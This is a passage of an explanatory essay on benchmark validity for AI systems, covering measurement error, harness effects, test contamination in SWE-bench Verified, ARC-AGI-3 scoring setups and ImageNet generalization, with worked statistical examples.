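# What Benchmark Scores Can Establish About AI Systems

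## Benchmarks, scores and the claims drawn from them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that gave surveyors a reference point for measuring heights. In AI, a benchmark is usually a set of questions with known answers, and the score is the share that a system gets right. Companies use these scores to promote new products. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks to determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

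People almost always use benchmark scores to judge something beyond the test questions. A buyer wants to know whether a system can do her accounts, and a regulator wants to know whether it is dangerous. Drawing such conclusions from a score requires an inference, which can be sound or unsound regardless of how high the score is.

### How a score is made

A benchmark might consist of 500 arithmetic word problems, called items, each with a reference answer. One item might read, "A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls. How many are left?" The reference answer is 73.

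The tester puts the item into a prompt, the text that the model receives, which may also contain instructions ("give only a number") or a few worked examples. The tester also decides whether the model may use a calculator, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. Many tests now add a scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The score applies to this whole arrangement, called the system under test, so a tester who rewrites the prompt is, strictly speaking, testing a different system.

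A scoring rule then turns each answer into a number. For arithmetic, the obvious rule gives 1 if the final figure matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. But a program that looks for digits will mark "seventy-three" wrong, and an answer that came out right because two mistakes cancelled will get full marks. For other tasks, the choice of rule matters more. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, allowed a model five guesses per picture. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives the example of a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan scores perfectly, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign fails, even though all five of its guesses would be sensible for a picture of a dog sitting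 in a street.

The last step is to average. With n items and item scores s₁ to sₙ,

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Suppose a model answers 450 of the 500 problems correctly, for a score of 90%. Another model that answers 440 correctly scores 88% and ranks one place lower on the leaderboard, the public table that ranks systems by score. Averaging discards information about which problems a model failed. The first model would score 90% whether its 50 failures were scattered across the test or were all the problems that involve fractions.

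A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset, a scoring rule and, usually, a ranking. The definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also requires a research community to adopt the dataset and metric as a shared basis for comparison and treat them as representing some task or ability. People therefore decide what the 500 problems represent, and they can decide badly.

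### From promises to measured performance, and back

For its first thirty years, AI research had few benchmarks. Its main American funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gave large grants with few conditions, and researchers showed their results by running programs on small artificial problems such as puzzles and simulated blocks. One researcher interviewed for the study *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) summed up the performance metric of the period as "Oh my God it does that?"

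Early predictions about AI went far beyond the results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews, cites Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, called the mistake behind such forecasts the "fallacy of the first step": when a program does one thing that people do, its makers conclude that they can get from there to general intelligence.

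By the mid-1980s funders had lost patience. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Research groups would all work on the same task and share their methods, and the group whose program was most accurate on recordings none of them had seen would win the grant. Other accounts give more of the credit for the idea to Fred Jelinek of IBM. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first round in 1987, between a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical one from BBN Technologies. The statistical program got slightly more words right, which could have been a fluke. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively.

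The arrangement became known as the "common task framework". Its essential part is the held-out data. A program can do well on examples it has already seen by memorizing them, so researchers need new examples to tell whether it has learned anything that generalizes. In the same years David Aha, then a graduate student, put a public collection of datasets online. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that such datasets came in two parts, one for training and one for testing, and that researchers could rank their algorithms by the results on the testing part. Researchers had long split data this way, but reusing the same split for an ongoing competition was new, and the rest of the field soon copied it.

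The early contests were evidence that one method transcribed a certain kind of recording better than another. This was a modest result, but years of argument between rival schools had failed to establish anything like it. Counting correct words takes no account of whether a mistake ruins the sense of a sentence, and BBN's victory was not evidence that its program understood English.

This restraint has weakened with large language models, which learn to predict text and can then attempt almost any task that a person can put into words. Nobody can test every use separately, so people want to measure something more general. Freiesleben and Zezulka find this ironic, because benchmarks were introduced to move attention away from sweeping claims about general intelligence, and researchers now use benchmark scores as evidence for those same claims. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking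 To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), new benchmarks for language models purport to measure anything from specialist expertise to "general intelligence".

### Six conclusions from one score

Someone who learns that the model got 450 of 500 word problems right might conclude any of the following.

1. It answered 450 of these 500 problems correctly.
2. It would answer about 90% of similar problems correctly.
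3. It would do well on other mathematics tests.
4. It can reason mathematically.
5. It cannot do some harder thing, such as prove a new theorem.
6. It will behave acceptably in use, for instance as a tutor for schoolchildren.

The order roughly follows how much a person has to assume beyond the score itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M implies the inference I only together with further assumptions A. They take the approach from educational and psychological testing, where examiners have long had to defend the conclusions they draw from a pupil's marks.

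Even the report that the model got 450 problems right rests on some assumptions, since the answer key might contain errors or the scoring program might have misread some replies, but a patient person can check for both by hand. The claim about similar problems is a generalization from the sampled items to others from the same source. It requires that the items be new to the model and a fair sample of that source, and that the sample be large enough to keep sampling error small. The claim that the model will do well on other mathematics tests is an extrapolation, because those tests may include geometry, proofs or longer sentences, which the 500 problems do not cover. The claim that the model can reason mathematically goes beyond any list of tests, because it credits the model with an ability that is supposed to explain its results.

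Of the remaining two conclusions, the claim that the model *cannot* do something requires ruling out that it would have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or the right tools. The other, a claim about behaviour in use, concerns things the arithmetic test did not measure. A model could be an acceptable tutor without being able to prove a new theorem, or the reverse, so a later conclusion on the list does not necessarily include the earlier ones. Within a single line of argument, however, the steps do depend on one another. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow an image from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who compared the steps to the spans of a bridge, which no one can cross if one span fails, even if the others are sound.

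### Capabilities, propensities and constructs

A capability is what a system is able to do, which can differ from what it did on one occasion. The model may well be able to solve some of the 50 problems it got wrong, and it may have guessed a few of the 450 it got right. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats a capability as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. The paper contrasts this with an accuracy figure, which depends on one particular mix of questions. Replacing 100 easy word problems with 100 hard ones will probably lower the accuracy, even though the model has not changed.

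Properties of this sort, which nobody can observe directly and testers must infer from results, are called constructs. Intelligence is the familiar human example, and mathematical reasoning ability is another. A score has construct validity if evidence and theory support reading it as a measure of a named construct.

A propensity is what a system tends to do when it is free to do otherwise, such as flattering the user or answering confidently without knowing the answer. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts what a system "tends to" do with what it "can" do, which is its capability, and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI as one of the sources that call for attention to propensities. The paper describes a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. The system keeps making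 poor assignments, though it could find the best ones if age and gender were hidden from it. Someone who looked only at its results might mistake the bias for a lack of skill.

Capabilities and propensities also differ in a way that matters for testing. More of a capability is never a drawback on a task that calls for it, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. In an example from the same paper, a system has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10, though both may be able to work out the averages.

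If the 500 word problems are evidence about any hidden property, that property is a capability, but how a tutor treats its pupils depends heavily on propensities. A model that can work through a child's homework step by step may still tend to give the child the answer.

### What it takes to know

Someone who believes one of the six conclusions, and is right, still may not know it. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) sets out the traditional account, on which a person knows a proposition when it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. Because knowledge requires truth, nobody knows that the model would solve 90% of similar problems if it would in fact solve only 70%, however carefully they ran the test. Belief here means being settled on the matter, not just thinking it likely. The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses, such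 as that of a man who calls "tails" and turns out to be right. Philosophers disagree about what justification consists in, and reliabilists tie it to whether the process that produced the belief usually yields true ones.

Most philosophers now think that these conditions are necessary but insufficient. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people searching for water on a hot day. They see a mirage and take it for water, but when they get there they happen to find water under a rock. They believed there was water in that place, had good reason to, and were right, yet it seems wrong to say that they knew. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in a short 1963 paper, and the difficulty of accommodating them is now called the Gettier problem.

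A benchmark score can lead a tester to a belief that is true and justified but is still not knowledge. For example, a tester sees that a model solved 450 of 500 problems and concludes that it would solve about 90% of similar problems. The benchmark's makers, whom she has good reason to trust, have mistakenly assured her that the problems were never published. In fact, the problems and their answers leaked into the model's training data, and it reproduced most of the answers from memory. The model also happens to solve about 90% of new problems, so her belief is true. She still does not know it, because a model that had memorized the same answers but was hopeless at new problems would have received the same score.

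Philosophers have tried to rule out such luck by adding a further condition. One suggestion is that a person must not reason from anything false. That would handle the tester, who relied on a false assurance, but not cases where a belief is true by luck without any false premise. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that the belief must be sensitive, meaning that the person would not believe the proposition if it were false. No analysis of knowledge has won general acceptance, but the idea that knowledge excludes luck is much less controversial, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* traces it back at least to Bertrand Russell in 1912. Whether or not Nozick's condition works as part of a definition, it gives a useful check on any reading of a score, namely whether the score would have been lower if the model lacked the ability.

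Knowing that a system does something is also different from understanding why. DARPA's contests gave good grounds for believing that the statistical program transcribed more words correctly, but they did not show why. The model with 450 correct answers might work through each problem step by step, or it might recognise a few dozen common types of problem and slot the numbers into the usual places. Both methods could produce identical results on the 500 items, but the results would differ if someone added an irrelevant sentence to each problem or asked for something in an unfamiliar form. A person who understood how the model gets its answers could predict which of those changes would lower its score, while anyone else would have to run another test.

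## From a set of answers to expected performance

A score of 450 out of 500 on a set of arithmetic problems records how a model performed once, under one set of conditions. A tester can use that score to support a claim about untried problems only if she knows exactly which system was tested and has some reason to think that the 500 problems resemble the untried ones.

### What takes the test

A language model needs other programs to answer the questions on an arithmetic test. The model is at its core a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words, coded as numbers) and returns a score for every token that might come next. A tokenizer turns the question into tokens. Another program converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, over and over, until there is an answer. The most familiar setting for picking tokens is temperature. At a temperature of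 zero, the program always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often, so the same question can get different answers. The full setup also includes a prompt and, for longer tasks, a scaffold.

Testers have to decide which parts of the setup belong to the model and which are conditions of the test. A sensible convention from the philosophy of model evaluation is to count whatever testers hold fixed in every test of a model as part of it, and whatever they vary as a condition. For most language models, this makes the trained parameters part of the model and the prompt and temperature conditions, since testers routinely change those. If a company wraps a model in software that nobody ever removes, the wrapped version counts as a new model.

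This is only a convention and should be judged by its usefulness. It is useful mainly as a reminder that a score belongs to a system under test, not to the model alone. A claim about the model in general requires results from several sets of conditions, or some reason to think that the conditions make little difference.

Prompt wording and temperature sometimes make little difference to a score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, uses GPQA-Diamond as the main example in *Why benchmarking is hard*. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions. Four widely used testing programs set different default temperatures for it, from 0 to 1, and word the instructions differently. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss under various prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, the 6-point spread was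 not statistically significant, and repeated runs of an identical setup varied about as much.

Scaffolds affect scores far more. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a system solves a problem if its code changes pass tests it cannot see. Epoch AI changed only the scaffold on this benchmark and moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The list of problems can also vary, as when OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 because of infrastructure trouble.

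The company that runs the model can matter even more. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many firms run them for paying customers. Epoch AI sent the GPQA-Diamond questions to the same models at different firms. For GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, The Decoder reported from Epoch AI's chart that accuracy was around 80% at some of the 15 providers and below 40% at others. The gap presumably came from how the providers ran the model. Some firms rejected requests when too many arrived, some returned empty replies, and some cut answers off earlier than advertised. With gpt-oss, Amazon's service never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

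Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers, after up to three retries, because it wanted to compare the firms. In its regular published results, it normally makes sure that no such errors remain. Both policies make sense, because a customer buying GLM-4.6 from one of these firms wants the failures included, while a researcher measuring how much science the model has learned does not.

### One model with two scores

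ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one setup and 70.3% on another (results reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The 100% run cost about $4,100, against $24,200 for the other.

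The two setups differ in what the model keeps between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published when an earlier version of the model came out, describes both. With the standard harness (another word for scaffold), the model keeps only the notes it writes. With what ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning, and the software summarizes long histories. The earlier version scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

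ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before acting, in six steps from "none" to "max". With the adapter, every score fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, with the lowest at "low" rather than "none". Whether Astra appears to depend heavily on reasoning effort therefore depends on which setup a tester uses. Changing one condition at a time would not have revealed this.

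OpenAI had run into the memory problem that summer. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test, which was surprisingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low score to the harness. The software threw away the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI switched on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

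After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* complained that OpenAI had declared the age of artificial general intelligence on the strength of the 99.9% score. The complaint is fair, but the headline goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same settings, though on a different set of games, so evidently neither the harness nor the model produces 99.9% alone. The main danger is comparing scores across harnesses. Anyone who compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% credits the new model with the effect of a software change. On the standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

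The right harness to look at depends on the reader's question. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and it thinks a future general intelligence ought to manage under those conditions. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products, which makes sense for someone deciding whether to buy them. A uniform interface does not guarantee a fair comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface, without features that the interface for Anthropic's Claude models already had.

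ARC Prize now reports both results, so the harness is a condition of the test under the convention above. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has a separate score for each harness rather than one score. For ChatGPT users, however, the memory settings are part of the product because OpenAI leaves them on.

### Observed error and expected error

Suppose the tester has written down every setting and will make claims only about the arithmetic model under those settings. She can now turn to the step from these 500 problems to others from the same source. Statisticians usually put this in terms of errors. Let f be the system, xᵢ a problem and yᵢ its reference answer, and let the loss ℓ be 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *empirical error* is the average loss over the n problems in the test:

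R̂(f) = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n.

Here it is 50/500, or 10%. The *expected error* is the average loss over everything the source might produce:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X and Y are a problem and its answer drawn at random from the source, and E stands for the average over all such draws. Nobody can observe R(f), because that would take an unlimited supply of problems. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow a tester to treat R̂(f) as an estimate of it:

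1. The items are independent of the model. In particular, nobody trained the model on them.
2. Each item is a separate random draw from one and the same source.
3. There are enough items.

If the first two conditions hold, the empirical error converges to the expected error as the number of items grows, by the law of large numbers. How many items are enough depends on the claim. A few dozen may be enough to show that a system gets more than half of the items right, but showing that it is two points better than its rival can take thousands.

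Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that the conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. A random sample may be enough even if the draws are not fully independent. The model and test can also be linked to some extent, for instance when developers repeatedly consult the same test set, although the margin of error may then grow considerably.

### What 500 problems can settle

Assume for now that the conditions hold. Another 500 problems from the same source would probably not give exactly 450 correct answers again. The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the expected score through the luck of the draw. For a share p of correct answers on n items, it is

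SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/500) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87.4% to 92.6%. If testers kept drawing new sets of 500 problems and computed an interval from each in this way, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the expected score. Because n stands under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many problems, 2,000 in this case.

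The tester cannot know that the expected score is exactly 90%, because it almost certainly isn't. She may well be able to know that it lies within the interval, roughly 87% to 93%, because she formed that belief by a method that is usually right, as reliabilists require. But the method is usually right only when the three conditions hold, and applying the formula does not test whether they do.

Suppose a rival model gets 440 of the same 500 problems right, for a score of 88% with a standard error of about 1.45 points. The simplest way to compare the two models is to treat their scores as if they came from separate tests. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.34² + 1.45²) ≈ 2.0 points, and the interval for the first model's lead runs from −1.9 to 5.9 points. Since zero lies well inside that interval, the rival may be just as good, or better.

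This comparison wastes information, because both systems worked on the same problems and a hard problem tends to defeat both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends looking at the difference question by question, which statisticians call a paired analysis. Suppose the results break down like this:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 420 | 30 |
| **Model wrong** | 20 | 30 |

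The model and its rival got the same result on 450 of the problems. The lead comes entirely from the other 50, of which the model alone solved 30 and the rival alone solved 20. The standard error of the paired difference is √((50/500 − 0.02²)/500), or about 1.4 points, so the interval narrows to between −0.8 and 4.8 points, which still includes zero. If each system were equally likely to win each of those 50 problems, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five.

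So neither analysis establishes that one system is better than the other. They could still differ, since the interval also includes a lead of nearly 5 points. If the systems disagree as often as they do here, a tester would need roughly 1,950 problems for the paired analysis, or 3,800 for separate tests, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2 points.

The same 2-point lead could also have been convincing. If the systems had disagreed on only 14 problems, and the model had been right on 12 of them, chance would be a poor explanation. A leaderboard that shows only scores of 90 and 88 does not distinguish these cases, which is a good argument for publishing results item by item.

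### Luck in the answers, and in the rankings

A score depends on luck in which problems were chosen and, when the temperature is above zero, on luck in the answers too. If the model always solves 400 of the 500 problems and has an even chance on each of the other 100, it scores 90% on average, but a second run on the same problems will typically land about a point higher or lower. The tester can reduce the luck in the answers by averaging repeated runs, but this does not reduce the luck in the choice of problems. With ten runs, the standard error for new problems from the same source falls only from 1.3 points to 0.95, and with a hundred runs it is still 0.9.

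Rankings make this worse. If someone enters the same model on a leaderboard twenty times under different names, on average the best copy will score about 92% and the worst about 88%, and some copies will look better than others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns against simply testing every pair of systems in such a table. Twenty entries make 190 pairs, so with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about nine or ten pairs would seem to differ even if all the entries were equally good. The paper instead fits a single statistical model to all the systems.

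The standard error also grows when test items are variants of one another. If the author of the arithmetic test wrote 100 problems and made five versions of each by changing the numbers, a system that can do one version can probably do the other four. In the extreme case, where it always gets all five right or all five wrong, the 500 answers provide only as much evidence as 100 separate problems would. The standard error is then 3 points instead of 1.3, and the interval widens to about 84% to 96%.

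Adjusting for such families, or for repeated answers to the same item, can greatly increase the standard error. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reports that the corrected standard error can be more than three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the arithmetic test, the true standard error would be between 2.2 and 3.4 points, and a 2-point lead would be even weaker evidence of a real difference.

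### When the model has seen the answers

Contamination breaks the condition that the items be independent of the model. A simple case shows the size of the problem. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share c of the items and can solve a share p of new ones. Its expected score is

c + (1 − c)p.

If the model has memorized a fifth of the items, a score of 90% corresponds to 87.5% on new problems. If it has memorized three fifths, the same score corresponds to 75%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points in both cases, because it measures random variation in which problems were sampled and leaves out bias. A larger test with the same share of leaked items would only put a narrower interval around the wrong number. Pairing does not help much either, because it cancels out the difficulty of the problems but not the advantage of a model that has memorized more of them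 than the model it is compared with.

In practice nobody knows c. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. Over six months the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9%, a smaller change than a new scaffold can cause. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

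OpenAI picked out 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems. One problem is to make a program handle a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution fails if its author chose another name. Another problem's description covers one bug, but its tests check that three are fixed.

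OpenAI examined only problems where o3 had struggled, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A system that wrote sound code but failed all of them would score at most about 84%. The best systems scored 80.9%, so they may already have been close to that limit.

A model could get past that limit by knowing the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a snippet of its description. Claude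 Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification code, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

The two defects reinforce each other. A programmer who has never seen the official solution will often fail a flawed test that a model will pass if it remembers that solution. On those problems, a higher score may well reflect more memorization rather than more skill.

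The questioning showed that all three models had seen some of the problems in training. It did not show how often they used what they remembered, so it is unclear how much of the 80.9% came from memory. The models could no doubt have solved many of the problems without it. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. That is believable for the last few points of progress, but the audit is much weaker evidence about the first seventy.

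OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By the time of the audit, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a system that passes 80.3% must be passing many broken ones. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes, so the flaws can raise a score as well as lower it.

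Keeping the items secret is the obvious defence against contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that runs models on data their developers cannot see. Secrecy protects the items' independence, but they can still be as badly made or as unusual as public ones.

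### A sample of what?

The condition that items be random draws from one source assumes that the source exists. It clearly does when a computer program generates the baker problems by picking names and numbers from lists. The program is the source, and anyone can use it to generate 500 more.

SWE-bench Verified is a harder case. It draws on solved problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair and clear. The 500 can loosely be treated as a sample of clear, solved problems from those 12 projects. They are not a random sample of Python programming, because nobody chose the projects at random from all Python projects. Even if somebody had, a claim about Python projects in general would rest on a sample of 12, however many problems each project supplied.

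*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, separates two quantities that a single score can stand for. In ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The right margin of error depends on which one a person claims to know. In the earlier example of a model that always solves 400 problems and has an even chance on each of the other 100, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is 1 point after one run and 0.3 after ten. For generalized accuracy, it is 1.3 points after one run and 0.95 after ten. Averaging over enough runs can remove almost all the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but not about generalized accuracy.

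A tester who doubts that any wider population of problems exists can therefore report only benchmark accuracy. That figure has no sampling error because her 500 problems are the whole population, as in a census. But it is of little use to a buyer, who needs the system to solve other problems.

She can also imagine a population consisting of all the problems that the same authors might have written under the same instructions. People can test a claim about this imaginary population. If the authors write another 500 problems in the same way, the model should score close to 90% on them. Researchers have done this kind of check on ImageNet. Nobody can do it for a benchmark whose makers never recorded how they chose the items.

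For some benchmarks even this makes little sense. The makers may have kept only questions that the models of the day got wrong, in which case the source changes whenever the models do. Or the items may be a handful of famous unsolved problems, and nobody can produce more of those on request. The formula still yields a standard error, but there is no expected score for the result to estimate. People can still reason by similarity, expecting a system that handled these tasks to handle another that is like them in the ways that matter. Such reasoning is common and often right, but its strength depends on whether they have picked out the features that matter, and another 5,000 items of the same kind would do little to help them identify those features.

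## From one benchmark to other tasks and real work

A tester who knows how well her model does on arithmetic problems may care more about how well it would do on a different mathematics test, or at a bookkeeper's work. To infer one from the other, she needs an argument that the tasks are alike, and evidence for that argument.

### Making the argument explicit

Educational testers have the same difficulty with exams. A university admits students on their exam marks but cares about how they will do in their courses, where they will meet few questions of the same kind. In his argument-based approach to this problem, Michael Kane treats validity as a feature of the conclusion drawn from a score, whereas some other theorists treat it as a feature of the test. On Kane's view, the same mark can support one conclusion but not another.

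Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the approach to machine learning in four steps:

1. State the intended conclusion, including the property it concerns and how widely it is meant to hold.
2. State the conditions that would make the conclusion follow from the score.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

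Suppose the tester's model scores 90% on word problems, and she wants to conclude that it will do well on school mathematics tests in general. This assumes, among other things, that models that are good at word problems are also good at geometry. She gives the model a geometry test and it scores 55%, so she narrows her conclusion to arithmetic. This assumes that the model can also do sums set out without a story, so she tests that too.

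This approach is simple. Its main benefit is that the conditions are written down, so a critic can challenge a particular one instead of objecting that benchmarks are unreliable. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that validity comes in degrees and can change with new evidence.

They separate two steps that people tend to run together. Extrapolation goes from the expected score on one benchmark to scores on other benchmarks. Two conditions are enough to justify it:

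- Scores stay similar when related problems and data replace the original ones.
- Scores under one scoring rule are informative about scores under other reasonable rules.

The requirement for scoring rules is weaker because changing the rule nearly always changes the score. For example, allowing five guesses instead of one helps every model. One can still hope that the models keep their order, or that a model's score under one rule can be used to estimate its score under another.

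Conceptualization goes from benchmarks to the task they stand for. "Image classification" means something like saying what is in a picture, while an image benchmark is only a long list of pictures with labels. Here there are three conditions:

- The benchmark's problem captures the essential aspects of the task.
- The data adequately represent the things that the task covers.
- The scoring rule reflects what it means to do the task well.

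Kane groups extrapolation and conceptualization together, and the boundary between them is blurry, but they need different evidence. A tester checks an extrapolation mostly by running more tests, and a conceptualization mostly by thinking about what the task involves. For example, ten image benchmarks might agree perfectly with one another even though all ten accept only one label per picture, and their agreement would not reveal that limitation.

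Some tasks are too vague for conceptualization to work. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argued that only a well-specified task can be turned faithfully into a benchmark. Image classification is specific enough that a benchmark is worth attempting.

### Did ImageNet measure progress?

In the ImageNet Challenge, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The best-known improvement came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. Researchers adopted several techniques because they raised ImageNet scores, and those techniques are now standard in training neural networks. Most of the field took the falling error rate as a measure of progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka use this example to show how the four steps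 work in practice.

An error rate of 3.57% on the test pictures may not hold for more pictures of the same kind. Researchers used the same data for years and kept whichever designs did well on it, so they could have ended up with models that suited those particular pictures. Random sampling adds little uncertainty, because the test set had about 100,000 pictures, roughly 100 for each class, which gives a standard error of only about 0.06 points.

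In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this by building a new test set, following the original collection method as closely as they could. Nobody had tuned a model to the new pictures. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same.

Overuse of the old test set doesn't explain the drop well. The newest models followed the most years of adaptation to that set, so they should have lost at least as much accuracy as the older ones, but the gap was narrower for newer, more accurate models. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures must have differed from the old ones in some subtle way. This is a reason for caution about calling problems "similar", since the team carefully followed the original method for collecting pictures and every model still lost more than a tenth of its accuracy.

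To test extrapolation, one group tried 16 models trained on ImageNet on other collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Researchers later built LAIONet and ImageNot, two collections whose pictures differ in their makeup from ImageNet's. Accuracy again fell a long way, but the models kept their order.

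In the ImageNot study, Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt took six well-known learning algorithms that had brought gains on ImageNet, trained them from scratch on ImageNot, and found similar gains. This is better evidence of progress than testing finished models, which might owe their success to the pictures they learned from. Gains that recur after training on new pictures probably come from the algorithms themselves.

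But the stability has limits, and it is unclear exactly where they lie. Slightly corrupting or altering a picture can make a model's accuracy collapse, even when the change would hardly trouble a person.

### One label per picture

The conceptualization step depends on how ImageNet's makers chose and labelled their pictures. They picked the 1,000 classes at random from more than 5,000, except that they removed some obscure ones by hand, and later added 90 dog breeds to make the contest harder. The benchmark therefore partly tests the ability to tell dog breeds apart, which is an unusual part of image classification.

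The pictures came from web search engines. At least ten workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, looked at each one, and the makers threw out pictures on which the workers disagreed. This kept the labels accurate, but it probably also removed many confusing or unusual pictures of the kind a system would encounter in real use.

A more basic fault is that each picture has exactly one correct label. A later study estimated that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones, as when a dog is sitting in a street. Suppose each of those has two equally good labels and a perfect classifier gets a single guess. It will choose the official label half the time, so its score will be

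0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9,

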